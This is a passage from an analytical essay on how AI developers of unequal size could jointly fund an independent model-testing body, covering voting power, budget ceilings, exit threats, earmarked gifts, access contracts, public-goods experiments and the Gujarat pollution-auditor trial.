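| One vote for each firm, three needed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

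With a ceiling of 40 percent, the firms pay $40m, $36m, $14.4m, $7.2m and $2.4m. Any two of A, B and C then have a majority, since even B and C together reach 50.4 percent. A, D and E have only 49.6 percent, so D and E can't turn any losing group into a winning one. They have no power, although they pay $9.6m a year between them. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) calls such a member a dummy. In a smaller case from *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008), three members have 8, 7 and 2 votes, a motion needs 9, and all three have equal power.

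If the ceiling is raised by one point, to 41 percent, B and C together fall just short of half, so D and E matter again. Founders who choose a round number for the ceiling without calculating the index could accidentally leave their smallest members with no influence. This happened to Luxembourg, which had a vote in what is now the Council of the European Union from 1958 to 1972 but could never affect a result (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*).

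Petróczy mainly argues that founders should choose the required majority as carefully as they choose how votes are allocated. The study tests every required majority from 50 to 87 percent for the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, where votes depend largely on what each of 191 countries contributes. Countries' power most closely matches their share of the votes when the required majority is 58 or 59 percent.

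For the five firms, a voting threshold of 70 percent brings power closest to payments. At 75 percent, A and B must both agree for anything to pass, and they need no other firm. If the threshold is high enough to require unanimity, every firm has equal power. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) illustrates this with two members, one holding a single vote and the other holding one vote fewer than the number needed. Neither can pass anything alone, so they have equal power.

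Petróczy uses the Banzhaf index, which treats every combination of supporters as equally likely and counts how often one member's support is decisive. Under votes by size and a simple majority, A's Banzhaf index is 79 percent, almost the same as its Shapley-Shubik index. The two indices differ much more when one large member faces many small ones. If one member has 20 percent of the votes and 100 others split the rest equally, its power is 74 percent by the Banzhaf index and 25 percent by the Shapley-Shubik index. Petróczy cites work by the economist Dennis Leech suggesting that the Shapley-Shubik figure understates the largest member's real influence in such bodies. A testing body with one very large developer and dozens of small ones would be in this position.

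Both indices also assume that members have no standing alliances or obligations. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, so it might hesitate to vote against Google even when its vote would be decisive.

None of these rules is suitable for deciding whether to publish a damaging test of A's model. With votes by size, A can block publication. If A has to abstain, B, its closest competitor, holds 30 of the remaining 50 votes and can decide alone. Founders would do better not to let members vote on findings about particular firms.

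### What a ceiling costs

A ceiling limits the money available as well as the largest firm's influence. Under a ceiling *c*, the most a firm will pay is the smaller of *c* and what the body is worth to it. The body is feasible only if these amounts add up to at least the threshold:

Σ min(*c*, *v*ᵢ) ≥ *T*

Here *v*ᵢ is what the body is worth to firm *i*. If the sum exceeds *T*, the firms can reduce their payments until the total equals *T*. The table applies the condition to the example, in millions of dollars.

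| Ceiling | A | B | C | D | E | Most the firms could pay together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 175 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 125 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 105 |
| 28.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 10 | 5 | 81 |

Suppose the lowest feasible ceiling, *c*, is between $10m and $30m. A, B and C then pay *c* each, D pays $10m and E pays $5m. The total, 3*c* + $15m, reaches $100m when *c* is about $28.3m. The United Nations' ceiling of 22 percent would leave the body $19m short.

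Founders should stay well above the minimum, because at $28.3m D and E gain nothing by paying and C gains only $1.7m. How they share the excess also matters. If they divide it by firm size, D's bill reaches $10m when the ceiling falls to a third of the budget, and D leaves if the ceiling falls further.

Three members, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, can't cover the full budget if each member's share is capped below a third, however much they value the body. Even a 40 percent cap would be costly for the two smaller companies. If Google paid $40m of a $100m budget and the other two split the rest by third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would pay about $38m, up from $11m without a cap, and OpenAI about $22m, up from $6m.

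Because a large funder pays less in return for giving up votes, it has less reason to complain about this device than about most others, but the smaller firms have more, since they pay for its reduced influence.

### Leaving as a threat

At a threshold of $100m, A's threat to leave is powerful because the body can't open without A. When shares are set by size, closure would cost the other four firms $45m a year in lost gains and would cost A $30m. A therefore has no reason to leave over a decision that costs it less than $30m a year, and the other firms know this.

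The other firms may still give in to A's threat. Suppose the body wants to publish a result that would embarrass A, and publication is worth $4m to the other firms. If they think there is a one-in-ten chance that A will carry out its threat, publishing has an expected cost of $4.5m, so they do better to suppress the result even though A is probably bluffing.

A's influence also depends on its alternatives. Suppose A could hire its own auditor for $30m a year and get $55m in benefits. It would then gain $25m by acting alone, so leaving the shared body would cost it only $5m. The White House accord's signatories have promised to hire their own auditors, which may strengthen their position in the same way.

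A ceiling of 40 percent gives firm A more reason to stay, because it now gains $40m a year from the body instead of $30m. But if A left anyway, the ceiling would stop B from paying more than $40m. The remaining firms could then raise only $85m instead of $95m, so A would be harder to replace. Founders can avoid this by suspending the ceiling when a member leaves.

A sixth member or a donor could cover the $5m that the other four firms can't, but A would keep much of its leverage, as it would with a small state grant. Large funders do sometimes leave, as when the United States withdrew from the World Health Organization.

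### Changing who decides

The simplest way to separate votes from payment is to give each firm one vote. A still pays $50m, but its power falls from 80 percent to 20 percent. C, D and E can now outvote A and B. They could approve a new $20m-a-year programme and pay only $4m of it, so A would have good reason to call the rule unfair.

*Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) supports A's view. It treats proportionality as ideal when members get votes for contributing to a fixed purse. However, this fits a club that spends its members' money for their own benefit better than it fits an inspector. A's large payment is a reason to let it vote on the budget, but hardly on whether its own model passed. Founders could weight votes by size on the budget and use equal votes for most other matters.

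A company could also manipulate a system of equal votes. If A brought in two small companies that it controlled, it would have three of the seven votes, and its power would rise to 60 percent. The body could prevent this by counting affiliates as one member, as New York does when it adds up revenue.

A may also argue that a firm with no effective say won't keep paying. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) makes the related point that members who expect their complaints to work may put off leaving. Anthropic's investors are a partial counterexample. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, an independent trust will elect a majority of the company's board, and seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters. The company's expected valuation of $1.5tn suggests investors will accept limited control. But they hope for a profit and can sell their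 shares, while a testing body would offer A neither a profit nor shares to sell.

A double majority is a compromise in which a motion needs both more than half of the votes by size and the support of most members. Petróczy notes that the political scientists David Rapkin and Jonathan Strand have advocated one for the International Monetary Fund. For the five firms, it reduces A's power from 80 to 60 percent and doubles everyone else's. Combined with a 40 percent ceiling, it gives D and E 10 percent each, so they no longer pay without having any power.

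But a double majority lets more groups block a decision. With votes by size, A can still stop any motion alone, and C, D and E, which together pay only a fifth of the budget, can now stop one too. A could fairly object that it pays half the budget and still can't get a change approved without two other firms. A double majority is therefore better for changes to the body's rules than for urgent decisions about a dangerous model.

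If outside directors hold a majority, they can make many decisions without the firms' support. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. If all 22 vote, a motion needs 12 votes, so the public governors can pass one on their own, while the industry governors need at least two public votes. Thomas proposes a similar public majority for an AI regulator. The regulator's member firms would elect the industry governors instead of each appointing one, so no firm would be guaranteed a seat.

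New independent governors would need approval from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. Thomas wants every side to respect them, but the rule would also let the industry governors block anyone they feared. It can't be used to choose the first independent governors, so Thomas would have a statute name them or set up a selection committee. A private body would need some other neutral way to choose them.

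A board's independence can also erode as conflicts of interest among its public members gradually move it away from public priorities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy mention concerns about this "composition drift" at FINRA in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. FINRA requires independent governors to have no material business relationship with an industry member. That rule could be hard to meet in AI, where large developers sell to many employers and fund academic research.

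The largest payer may object that outside directors can commit its money without paying anything themselves. A budget cap that the directors could exceed only with the members' consent would partly answer this. But outside directors would still be vulnerable to A's threat to leave. If the body can't survive without A, even honest directors have to consider whether publishing one report is worth losing all future ones.

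### Making money harder to withdraw

Multi-year commitments postpone the threat to leave. If A must give two years' notice, the body will still receive $100m from A after A announces its departure, and will have time to look for replacements. Founders can also stagger the commitments so that A's and B's never expire at the same time. But A regains its leverage as its renewal date approaches, and it might give notice early just to put pressure on the body.

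The body also has to be able to collect payments. It might hesitate to sue its largest member, so it would be safer for A to deposit two years' payments with an outside trustee. But A would then be committing $100m to a body whose rules may change after A signs. A clause that lets a firm leave early if the rules change substantially would protect A, although every dispute could then become an argument about what counts as substantial.

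The Shared AI License Foundation uses exit terms instead. Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft set it up in April 2026 to share rights to patents on AI foundation models. The Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) explains that a departing member generally loses its licence to the other members' patents, while the other members keep the rights they already have to its patents. A member that has paid annual fees for at least three years can keep some of its rights. So a firm that leaves loses more than the firms that stay.

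A testing body could copy this by keeping the tools and test questions a departing firm had supplied and ending the firm's access to new ones. This would probably deter departures less than the patent terms do, because tests go out of date much faster than patents. A large contributor could also complain that it had equipped its competitors and then lost access to the result.

A reserve is easier to enforce because the body already has the money. If A left and the others kept paying their usual combined $50m a year, a reserve of $100m would keep the body open for two years. The firms could build one by paying 20 percent more for five years. A would then pay $60m a year, B $36m, C $14.4m, D $7.2m and E $2.4m, and every firm would still gain. But A would contribute $50m to a reserve meant mainly to let the body manage without A, and it might reasonably want some of that money back if it left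 on good terms. The body would also need a new source of income once the reserve ran out.

An endowment pays for the work out of investment returns, so it can last indefinitely. At a spending rate of 4 percent a year, it would need $2.5bn to cover the whole $100m budget, or $1.25bn to replace only A's payment. Just over $125m would close the $5m gap between the budget and the most the other firms would pay. Alphabet takes in $2.5bn in less than two days, so the largest developers could afford any of these sums.

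However, a donor of $2.5bn may insist on choosing the first directors or defining the body's purpose, which would give it lasting influence from a single payment. A donor without such terms may object that it could do nothing if the body became complacent because it never needed to ask for money. Returns of 4 percent would also soon be too little if testing costs kept rising with the size and number of models.

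Congress could weaken the threat to leave by making membership compulsory for firms that sell frontier models. Thomas also proposes a levy on computing providers, partly to reduce any single developer's leverage. Some firms would still have a lot of leverage under the levy. Google, for example, is both a large provider and a large developer.

The law limits what a private body can do with compulsory powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that courts have accepted private regulators when public officials keep ultimate authority, and that stronger powers call for more supervision. But closer supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The planned Standards Authority has no such supervision, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Compulsion also resolves only part of the large funder's objection, since a firm that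 can't leave can still lobby to weaken the law.

### Limits on earmarked gifts

An earmarked gift doesn't always change what the body does. Suppose it plans to spend $60m on tests for biological and cyber risks and $40m on tests for deception. If A earmarks its $50m for biological and cyber risks, the body can still carry out its plan by using everyone else's money for the rest. But if B also earmarks its $30m for those risks, only $20m remains for testing deception, so the two firms have halved that programme without a vote.

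A ban on earmarking would prevent this, but A could still tell the body informally what it prefers, or pay another organisation for the tests it wants. A ban could also reduce the body's funding, because A might be willing to pay another $10m for better biological testing but not for a general increase in the budget. It is also fair for the largest funder to ask what its money will pay for.

A narrower rule may therefore work better, one that bans earmarks on regular dues but lets the body accept extra gifts for work its directors have already approved. The body would also need to limit these gifts, because a programme that relies on them can end whenever the donor loses interest. Even then, a firm shouldn't be able to choose or pay the evaluators of its own model, since pooled payment is meant to prevent this.

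### Tying money to model access

Even a body with secure funding can do little if a developer won't let it examine a model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The CFR proposal would put multi-year funding and access to models, including those a company uses only internally, in the same agreement. This is meant to stop a company from quietly withdrawing either one.

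A combined contract would work best against partial withdrawal. Under separate contracts, A could keep paying its dues and retain the votes and good publicity that come with them, while giving evaluators less and less access. Under a combined contract, restricting access would also break the funding agreement, and the body could say so publicly. A firm could still leave altogether, and the combined contract might make its departure more damaging, because the body would also lose access to the firm's models in a dispute over money. A clause that continued access for a year after the last payment would reduce this risk.

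A large developer would give the body money and valuable secrets for several years. It might object that its competitors also fund the body and may later hire its evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a stable career, with conflict-of-interest rules, so that it isn't just a step towards a job at a developer. The contract could also let a firm suspend access after a security breach, but the firm might use a minor breach as an excuse to withhold access.

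The CFR proposal also divides the work to limit the influence of money. Only non-industry money would fund the writing of safety standards, and Nguyen and colleagues want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence that process. Developers would pay for shared testing tools. Organisations such as the research institute RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group, would carry out the evaluations.

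This would give developers no financial influence over the standards, but the standards would depend on governments and a small group of philanthropists. If the founders applied the rule strictly, they might also have to refuse donors whose wealth comes from shares in AI companies. The proposal doesn't specify who would pay for the evaluations themselves, which may be the most expensive part. Developers could also object that they were paying for the tools while others wrote the rules for using them.

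Contracts also can't easily guarantee that a developer's staff will speak openly to evaluators. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. An access agreement could at least list the staff whom evaluators may question and forbid the company from punishing them for answering.

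## Laboratory experiments with unequal contributors

Researchers have tested these predictions by paying people to play contribution games. Each player gets a sum of money or points, called an endowment, and decides how much of it to put into a common account. In a threshold game, every player earns a reward if the total reaches a set level. Researchers usually assign the endowments at random, so they can make a group more or less equal without changing anything else.

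### Games with a threshold

Bagnoli and McKee (1991), in *Voluntary Contribution Games*, tested the funding drive with refunds that Bagnoli and Lipman had analysed. They used groups of five or ten players, who all knew the threshold and one another's incomes and valuations. Groups generally succeeded, as Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem predicts. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated selection of collective action*, note that total payoffs in this experiment could be lower when players differed, especially in how much they valued the good.

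Amnon Rapoport and Ramzi Suleiman reported a less encouraging result in 1993. According to Corazzini and colleagues, groups with unequal endowments funded the good less often than groups with equal endowments, even though members of the unequal groups tended to give similar fractions of their endowments.

Two connected experiments in Beijing suggest why. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, had 558 people play in pairs for 20 rounds, then again with a new partner. In a typical round, about 90 percent of pairs with equal endowments reached the threshold. Fewer did when one player had two or three times as much as the other. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, reused three of the first study's five conditions and added new ones, including groups of four.

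In the most unequal pairs, one player got 36 points a round and the other got 12. If they contributed 24 between them, each earned 20. They could give equal fractions of their endowments, 18 and 6, which would leave the richer player 2 points better off than if nobody had contributed, and the poorer player 14 points better off. Or they could give 12 each, which would leave both 8 points better off but require the poorer player to give up its whole endowment.

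Equal sums and equal fractions are both easy to defend, and the players could not talk to each other. In about a quarter of the unequal pairs in the 2023 experiment, both players kept giving half of what they had. Other pairs settled on equal sums or a split in between, and some gave nothing. In a questionnaire afterwards, most players said equal fractions were fairest.

When unequal pairs failed, usually either the richer player or both players had given less than half of their endowment. A clear minority failed because only the poorer player gave too little. This way of assigning blame assumes that half is the right amount to give. A rich player who offered 12 points, expecting the other player to match it, would count as having given too little.

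The five invented firms would face a milder version of this conflict. In the Beijing game both players earned the same reward, so equal fractions gave almost all the gain to the poorer one. In the example, the body is worth more to the larger firms, and shares by size leave A with $30m of the $75m gain. Equal payments are not a serious alternative, because D and E would leave. The firms would be more likely to disagree over how to measure size, because charging Alphabet on its cloud revenue instead of its total revenue would change everyone's bill.

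A difference in productivity did much less harm than a difference in wealth. In some pairs, one player's points counted two or three times as much towards the threshold as the other's. These pairs succeeded about as often as equal ones, mostly by each giving half. In the 2026 experiment, a player who was both richer and three times as productive could reach the threshold alone by paying 20 points, while giving half each cost the pair 24. In some pairs the richer player did pay alone, although this left that player with no gain. A cloud company that can supply a testing body with computing more cheaply than anyone else would be in a similar position.

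Unequal pairs did worst in the first few rounds, when they often paid too little or too much, but they improved with practice. Wang and colleagues studied 276 students in groups of four and found that groups with two richer and two poorer members missed the threshold more often than equal groups throughout the game. Groups of four are closer to the problem of five firms, which is a reason to be cautious about the results from pairs.

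*Cooperation and Coordination in Threshold Public Goods Games with Asymmetric Players*, by An, Dong and colleagues (2023), is a mathematical companion to this work and contains no experiment. It describes every successful split for any number of unequal players. With two players the splits lie along a line, and with five they fill a four-dimensional shape. Each extra firm therefore adds a dimension along which the group can disagree, but the mathematics cannot predict which split people will choose.

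Christian Feige, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Jan Krämer studied players with different costs of contributing. Groups contributed more in total when they decided who should pay what by a binding unanimous vote instead of paying separately, but unequal costs made it harder for them to vote for exactly the threshold. In a related experiment, Feige and Ehrhart let players pay one another, and many groups used these transfers to shift contributions to the members who could make them most cheaply. AI developers could do the same by having one firm supply computing and the others pay it in cash.

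### Why some groups do much better than others

Other experiments use the threat of a disaster instead of a reward. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, put players in groups of six that had to collect €120 over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members had a 50 percent chance of losing all the money they had kept. Each player began with €40. In the unequal groups, the rules forced three players to pay €4 in each of the first three rounds and the other three to pay nothing, which left the first three with €28 each and the others with €40.

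Half of the equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. When players could make nonbinding announcements of how much they intended to give, success rose to seven groups in ten with equal endowments and six in ten with unequal ones. In successful groups, the richer players tended to signal early that they would make up the difference, and most of the inequality had disappeared by the end.

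Each condition had only ten groups. If inequality made no difference, a gap as large as the one between five successes and two would still occur by chance about a third of the time. The larger Beijing experiments make the finding more believable, although they don't test announcements.

Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) got a very different result with nearly the same game in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. They recruited 324 visitors, aged 11 to 73, at a fair in Barcelona. Groups of six again had to collect €120, and in the unequal groups the starting sums ranged from €20 to €60. Every group, equal or unequal, reached the target. The richest players gave about €28, or 47 percent of their starting sum, while the poorest gave about €14, or 71 percent.

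Part of the explanation is that failure cost players more on average in Barcelona than in the game that Tavoni and colleagues used. In their game, a player with €40 who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 for certain. A player who paid nothing and let the group fail had a 50 percent chance of keeping €40, an average of €20, so only caution or public spirit gave the player a reason to pay. In Barcelona, players lost everything with a probability of 90 percent if the group failed, so paying nothing and letting the group fail left a player with an average of only €4.

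That cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues used the same 90 percent risk with equal players, and only about half of those groups succeeded. The Barcelona players could see what each of the others had given, but the setting may also have mattered, since they were at a public event and the money they collected was to pay for planting trees. Because every group succeeded, the Barcelona experiment can't show whether inequality makes success less likely, but it is much better evidence about who pays.

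The table compares the threshold experiments for which success rates or payments are available. For the Beijing pairs, it gives results from the condition with unequal wealth and equal productivity.

| Experiment | Group size and endowments | Threshold | Success of equal groups | Success of unequal groups | Who paid in unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 2 players, up to 3 to 1 | half of total endowments | about 90% | lower | the richer player paid more points but a smaller fraction |
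| Tavoni and colleagues, no announcements | 6 players, €28 or €40 left | €120 | 50% | 20% | richer players made up the difference in successful groups |
| Tavoni and colleagues, announcements | 6 players, €28 or €40 left | €120 | 70% | 60% | as above |
| Vicens and colleagues | 6 players, €20 to €60 | €120 | 100% | 100% | richest 47% of endowment, poorest 71% |
| Corazzini and colleagues | 4 players, 34 to 76 tokens | 132 of 220 tokens | 50% | 54% | similar fractions in the more successful groups |

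The last row seems to contradict the Beijing results, since inequality did no harm in that experiment. But its players also had to choose among eight possible projects. They could already fail to agree on a project, so disagreement over shares may have added little difficulty. Each token above the threshold also still paid something to everyone, whereas points above the threshold in Beijing were wasted.

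The payment rules also differed. In Barcelona, players paid gradually, saw the running total and could make up a shortfall in a later round. In Beijing, every round was a separate game, and a group that fell short lost that round's reward for good. A testing body could give firms time to make up a shortfall by opening its yearly funding drive several months before the money is due and publishing the total as pledges arrive.

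### Games without a threshold

A research fund has no sharp minimum, so most of the relevant evidence comes from linear games, in which each token put into the common account earns the same return. Each player does best by giving nothing, even though the group does best if everyone gives everything. So besides agreeing on a split, which is the main difficulty in threshold games, players need a reason to give at all.

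Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, pooled data from 24 published experiments of this kind, with 7,650 participants in groups of three to five. Equal groups contributed 59 percent of their endowments on average, and unequal groups 46 percent. Players whose endowment was above their group's median gave 43 percent of it, and the rest gave 55 percent.

The gap in giving between richer and poorer players grows with inequality. Suchon and Théroude measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 in a large group when one member has everything. At a coefficient of 0.06, their model predicts that richer players give 53 percent and poorer players give 56 percent. At 0.45, it predicts 31 percent for richer players and 51 percent for poorer ones. The gap widens mainly because richer players give less,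 while poorer players' giving changes little.

The five invented firms have a coefficient of 0.48, close to the highest in the pool. If A and B behaved like the richer players at 0.45, and C, D and E like the poorer ones, A and B would supply 71 percent of a research fund although they make up 80 percent of the industry. That difference is modest, and the larger loss would be in the fund's total, because the firms with most of the money would give a smaller fraction of it than the others gave of theirs.

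In *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions*, Chan, Mestelman and colleagues (1996) tested the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, in which the rich pay for most of the shared good. The groups' total contributions fit the model's predictions, including the prediction that they would rise as incomes became less equal. But poorer players gave more than it predicted and richer players gave less, which counts against Mancur Olson's argument that small members exploit large ones.

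The rising total conflicts with the pooled data, but the incentives differ. In the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, a rich enough player gains by contributing even if nobody else does, so concentrating income can increase total contributions. In a linear game, no player gains by contributing, and cooperation depends on people giving because others do. Suchon and Théroude suggest that people try to match the fraction others contribute, but that this costs a rich player more money. They did not find the widening gap in the first round, so it probably develops as players respond to one another.

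Wang and colleagues found that inequality helped groups in their linear games, which had no threshold. Groups earned the most when the richer players were also the more productive ones, but the same arrangement lowered earnings in the threshold games. Players in the linear games could reward each other's generosity by matching it, and full contributions were an obvious goal. When there was a threshold, a generous payment by one player gave the other a reason to pay less.

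This suggests that a large AI developer should treat the two kinds of body differently. Giving generously to a research fund may encourage others to give, particularly if the large firm can do more with the money, but a generous contribution to a testing body may only reduce what the others pay, unless the firms have already agreed on their shares.

### When the group must choose what to fund

Most threshold experiments offer a single project, but a safety body has to choose what to test. In the experiment by Corazzini and colleagues, 240 people, mostly students in Venice, played online in groups of four for 12 rounds and earned about €14 each. Every group had 220 tokens a round and eight projects to choose from, and a project needed 132 tokens to succeed. Four of the projects were plainly worse than the other four, and the groups never funded them.

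In some groups, each member had a different favourite among the four good projects and would earn a bonus of 39 points from it, compared with 27 from the other three. The researchers also varied whether the members had equal endowments.

| Members' endowments | Members' favourites | Rounds in which a project succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| equal | none | 50% |
| equal | different | 34% |
| unequal | none | 54% |
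| unequal | different | 57% |

When members had different favourites, inequality made success more likely, because it gave them an obvious project to coordinate on. In the last row, 96 percent of the successes were on the richest member's favourite. Members could not talk, lobby or vote. In the first round, before the richest member could show any generosity, the three others together put an average of 42 tokens into the richest member's favourite and between 8 and 23 into each of their own. They presumably expected one another to do the same.

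The choice was also costly for the richest members. In the more successful of these groups, they contributed about 62 of their 76 tokens, while the poorest contributed about 24 of their 34. After the bonuses, the richest members earned about as much as everyone else.

For a testing body, the result means that A could get its preferred agenda without using any of its votes. Suppose that A most wants tests of whether AI models help with biological weapons, while C and D are more worried about deception. C and D may each back the biological tests only because they expect everyone else to. Capping A's payment might not prevent this, since A would still be the most conspicuous member.

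That might be harmless, or even useful, if A's priority was also the most serious danger. Some agreement is better than a body that never opens. But a large developer may prefer tests its own models pass easily, and the other firms would then be paying for an agenda that leaves out the largest developer's weaknesses.

The other players gave up little in this experiment. A member whose favourite lost missed 12 bonus points but still received at least 159 points from any funded project. By contrast, a developer whose main risk goes untested could lose most of the body's value and might leave instead of following A. However, groups rarely changed their first choice. Of the 60 groups, 49 funded the same project every time they succeeded, and only two switched.

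The first-year agenda therefore matters more than founders might assume. Founders could have independent scientists publish a ranked list of tests before anyone pledges money, to give the firms another option to coordinate on. Corazzini and colleagues recommend making other options more prominent, but they did not test whether this would counter the richest member's influence.

### Refunds, rebates, bonuses and minimum payments

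Refunds help most when the threshold is high. Charles Bram Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes tested them in *Voluntary Provision of Threshold Public Goods with Continuous Contributions* (1999). Without a refund, a high threshold discouraged players from funding the good, and a money-back guarantee made success more likely. Groups also did better when players could give any amount than when they had to give all or nothing. A safety body that offered each developer a single take-it-or-leave-it fee would lose the advantage of flexible contributions.

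Founders must also decide what to do with money above the threshold. Melanie Marks and Rachel Croson compared three rules in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* (1998). The excess was lost under the first, returned to contributors in proportion to what they had paid under the second, and spent on more of the shared good under the third. Players gave the most under the third. Founders who want a safety margin would probably do better to promise that any excess will pay for additional tests or go into the reserve than to offer refunds.

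Refund bonuses add a payment to the refund when a drive misses its threshold, as in Tabarrok's contract. In *Enhancing Fundraising with Refund Bonuses* (2017), Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested bonuses that grew with the size of the pledge. The bonuses made groups more likely to reach the threshold. In later work with Tabarrok, they limited the bonus to early pledges and again found that more drives succeeded.

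These results may not carry over to a body funded by developers, for two reasons. First, the researchers guarantee the bonus in the laboratory, and nobody doubts that they will pay it. Second, Corazzini and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on threshold games with several competing projects, including one on refund bonuses by Cason and Zubrickas, did not give players unequal wealth. If firms differ in size, a bonus proportional to the pledge would pay most to A, whose refusal is also most likely to make the drive fail. A could pledge $49m, decline to add the last dollars and collect the largest bonus.

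In *Mandatory Minimum Contributions, Heterogeneous Endowments and Voluntary Public-Good Provision* (2017), Claudia Keser, Andreas Markstädter and Martin Schmidt required players with unequal endowments to give at least a minimum and let them add more. The minimum was the same sum for everyone, the same fraction of each endowment, or a fraction that rose with the endowment. The rising fraction produced the largest contributions and left the players' earnings least unequal. Richer players gave a larger fraction of their endowments than poorer ones, which reverses the usual pattern in linear games.

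The researchers think the minimum worked partly by showing players what was expected of them. If so, a published scale of fees might help even where nobody can enforce it, though a voluntary scale is weaker than a rule the experimenter imposes. The game Keser and colleagues used had no threshold. Under a hard threshold, a minimum could leave the largest firm paying more than its size-based bill. Suppose the law made A to E pay half of their size-based bills, for a total of $50m. The body is worth more to A than the remaining $50m, so the others could stop at their minimum and wait for A to pay $75m in all.

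Simpler devices have worked too. In the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, groups succeeded more often when players could make non-binding announcements. Wang and colleagues' 2023 literature review lists two other devices that reduced the harm from unequal endowments: setting an intermediate target and asking players to contribute sums instead of fractions. But an intermediate target can become a stopping point. Vicens and colleagues describe work by Milinski and colleagues in which richer players made up for missing contributions when there was an intermediate target, yet groups reached the final target less often than the intermediate one. A testing body that announced a first goal of $50m would need to make clear that it could not open with only that sum.

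### From students to companies

The players in Beijing failed mostly because they couldn't agree in advance. Developers can put a schedule of payments into one contract that every firm signs on the same day, so willing firms should miss the threshold by accident far less often than students do. But a dispute over which schedule is fair could still keep the firms from signing.

Practice is harder to reproduce, because unequal pairs learned over 20 rounds, and a body that raises money once a year would need 20 years to give its members as many attempts. It would probably not survive two or three failures at the start. The first few rounds, when unequal groups did worst, are therefore the better guide for founders. Firms that already deal with one another do have some of this experience. For example, Google sells computing to Anthropic, so each knows how the other negotiates.

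Those dealings also allow bargains that the experiments rule out. A large firm could accept a higher share of the budget in return for better terms on an unrelated contract. This would make a deal easier to reach, much as transfers did for players with different costs, but the other members might never learn what they were really agreeing to.

The size of the stakes matters more for the amounts given than for the general pattern. In the experiments that Suchon and Théroude pooled, an endowment was worth about $6 on average in 1998 dollars and never more than $365. Students routinely gave half of it. No developer would give half of its revenue to a testing body, so the percentages can't carry over. The tendency of richer contributors to give a smaller fraction might carry over, since a manager at a large company can also point out that it already pays the most in absolute terms.

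Students were also spending money the researchers had just given them. A company's negotiators have to answer to people outside the negotiations for what they agree to pay. This may make them less generous, but it also gives them a reason to want a simple rule, such as "We pay the same rate as everyone else", which is easy to explain to a board. In this respect, the support for equal fractions in Beijing may be a useful guide to what companies would accept.

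AI developers differ in size more than the players in the threshold experiments did. The richest player had three times as much as the poorest, while Alphabet's third-quarter revenue was nearly 13 times OpenAI's. The players also knew the threshold and everyone's reward, whereas a developer has to guess what the body is worth to its competitors, and nobody can be sure that $100m will be enough.

Competition is the hardest difference to allow for. In the experiments, a student who earns 14 points while a partner earns 2 does the partner no harm. But if a testing body helps Anthropic's models win the trust of large customers, Google may lose some of those customers, so it could vote against a body that would save it money. Competition can also encourage firms to join, since a firm whose rivals have all joined may not want to explain to customers why it refused. A more realistic experiment would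 let players take one another's earnings in a market after each round and pay them according to how they finished relative to the rest of the group.

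## Field evidence on inspectors paid by those they inspect

A testing body has to report on the firms that pay for it, whereas the players in the laboratory paid for something they all enjoyed and were not inspected. Firms in other trades have long paid their own inspectors, and researchers have studied whether the payments bias the reports. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

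### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who measures its pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. The formal safeguards are strict. Auditors must renew their licence every two years, may not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose the licence for a false report.

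Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the audits were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. A random draw put 233 plants in the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

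- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough for a proper audit and a small profit. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
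- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

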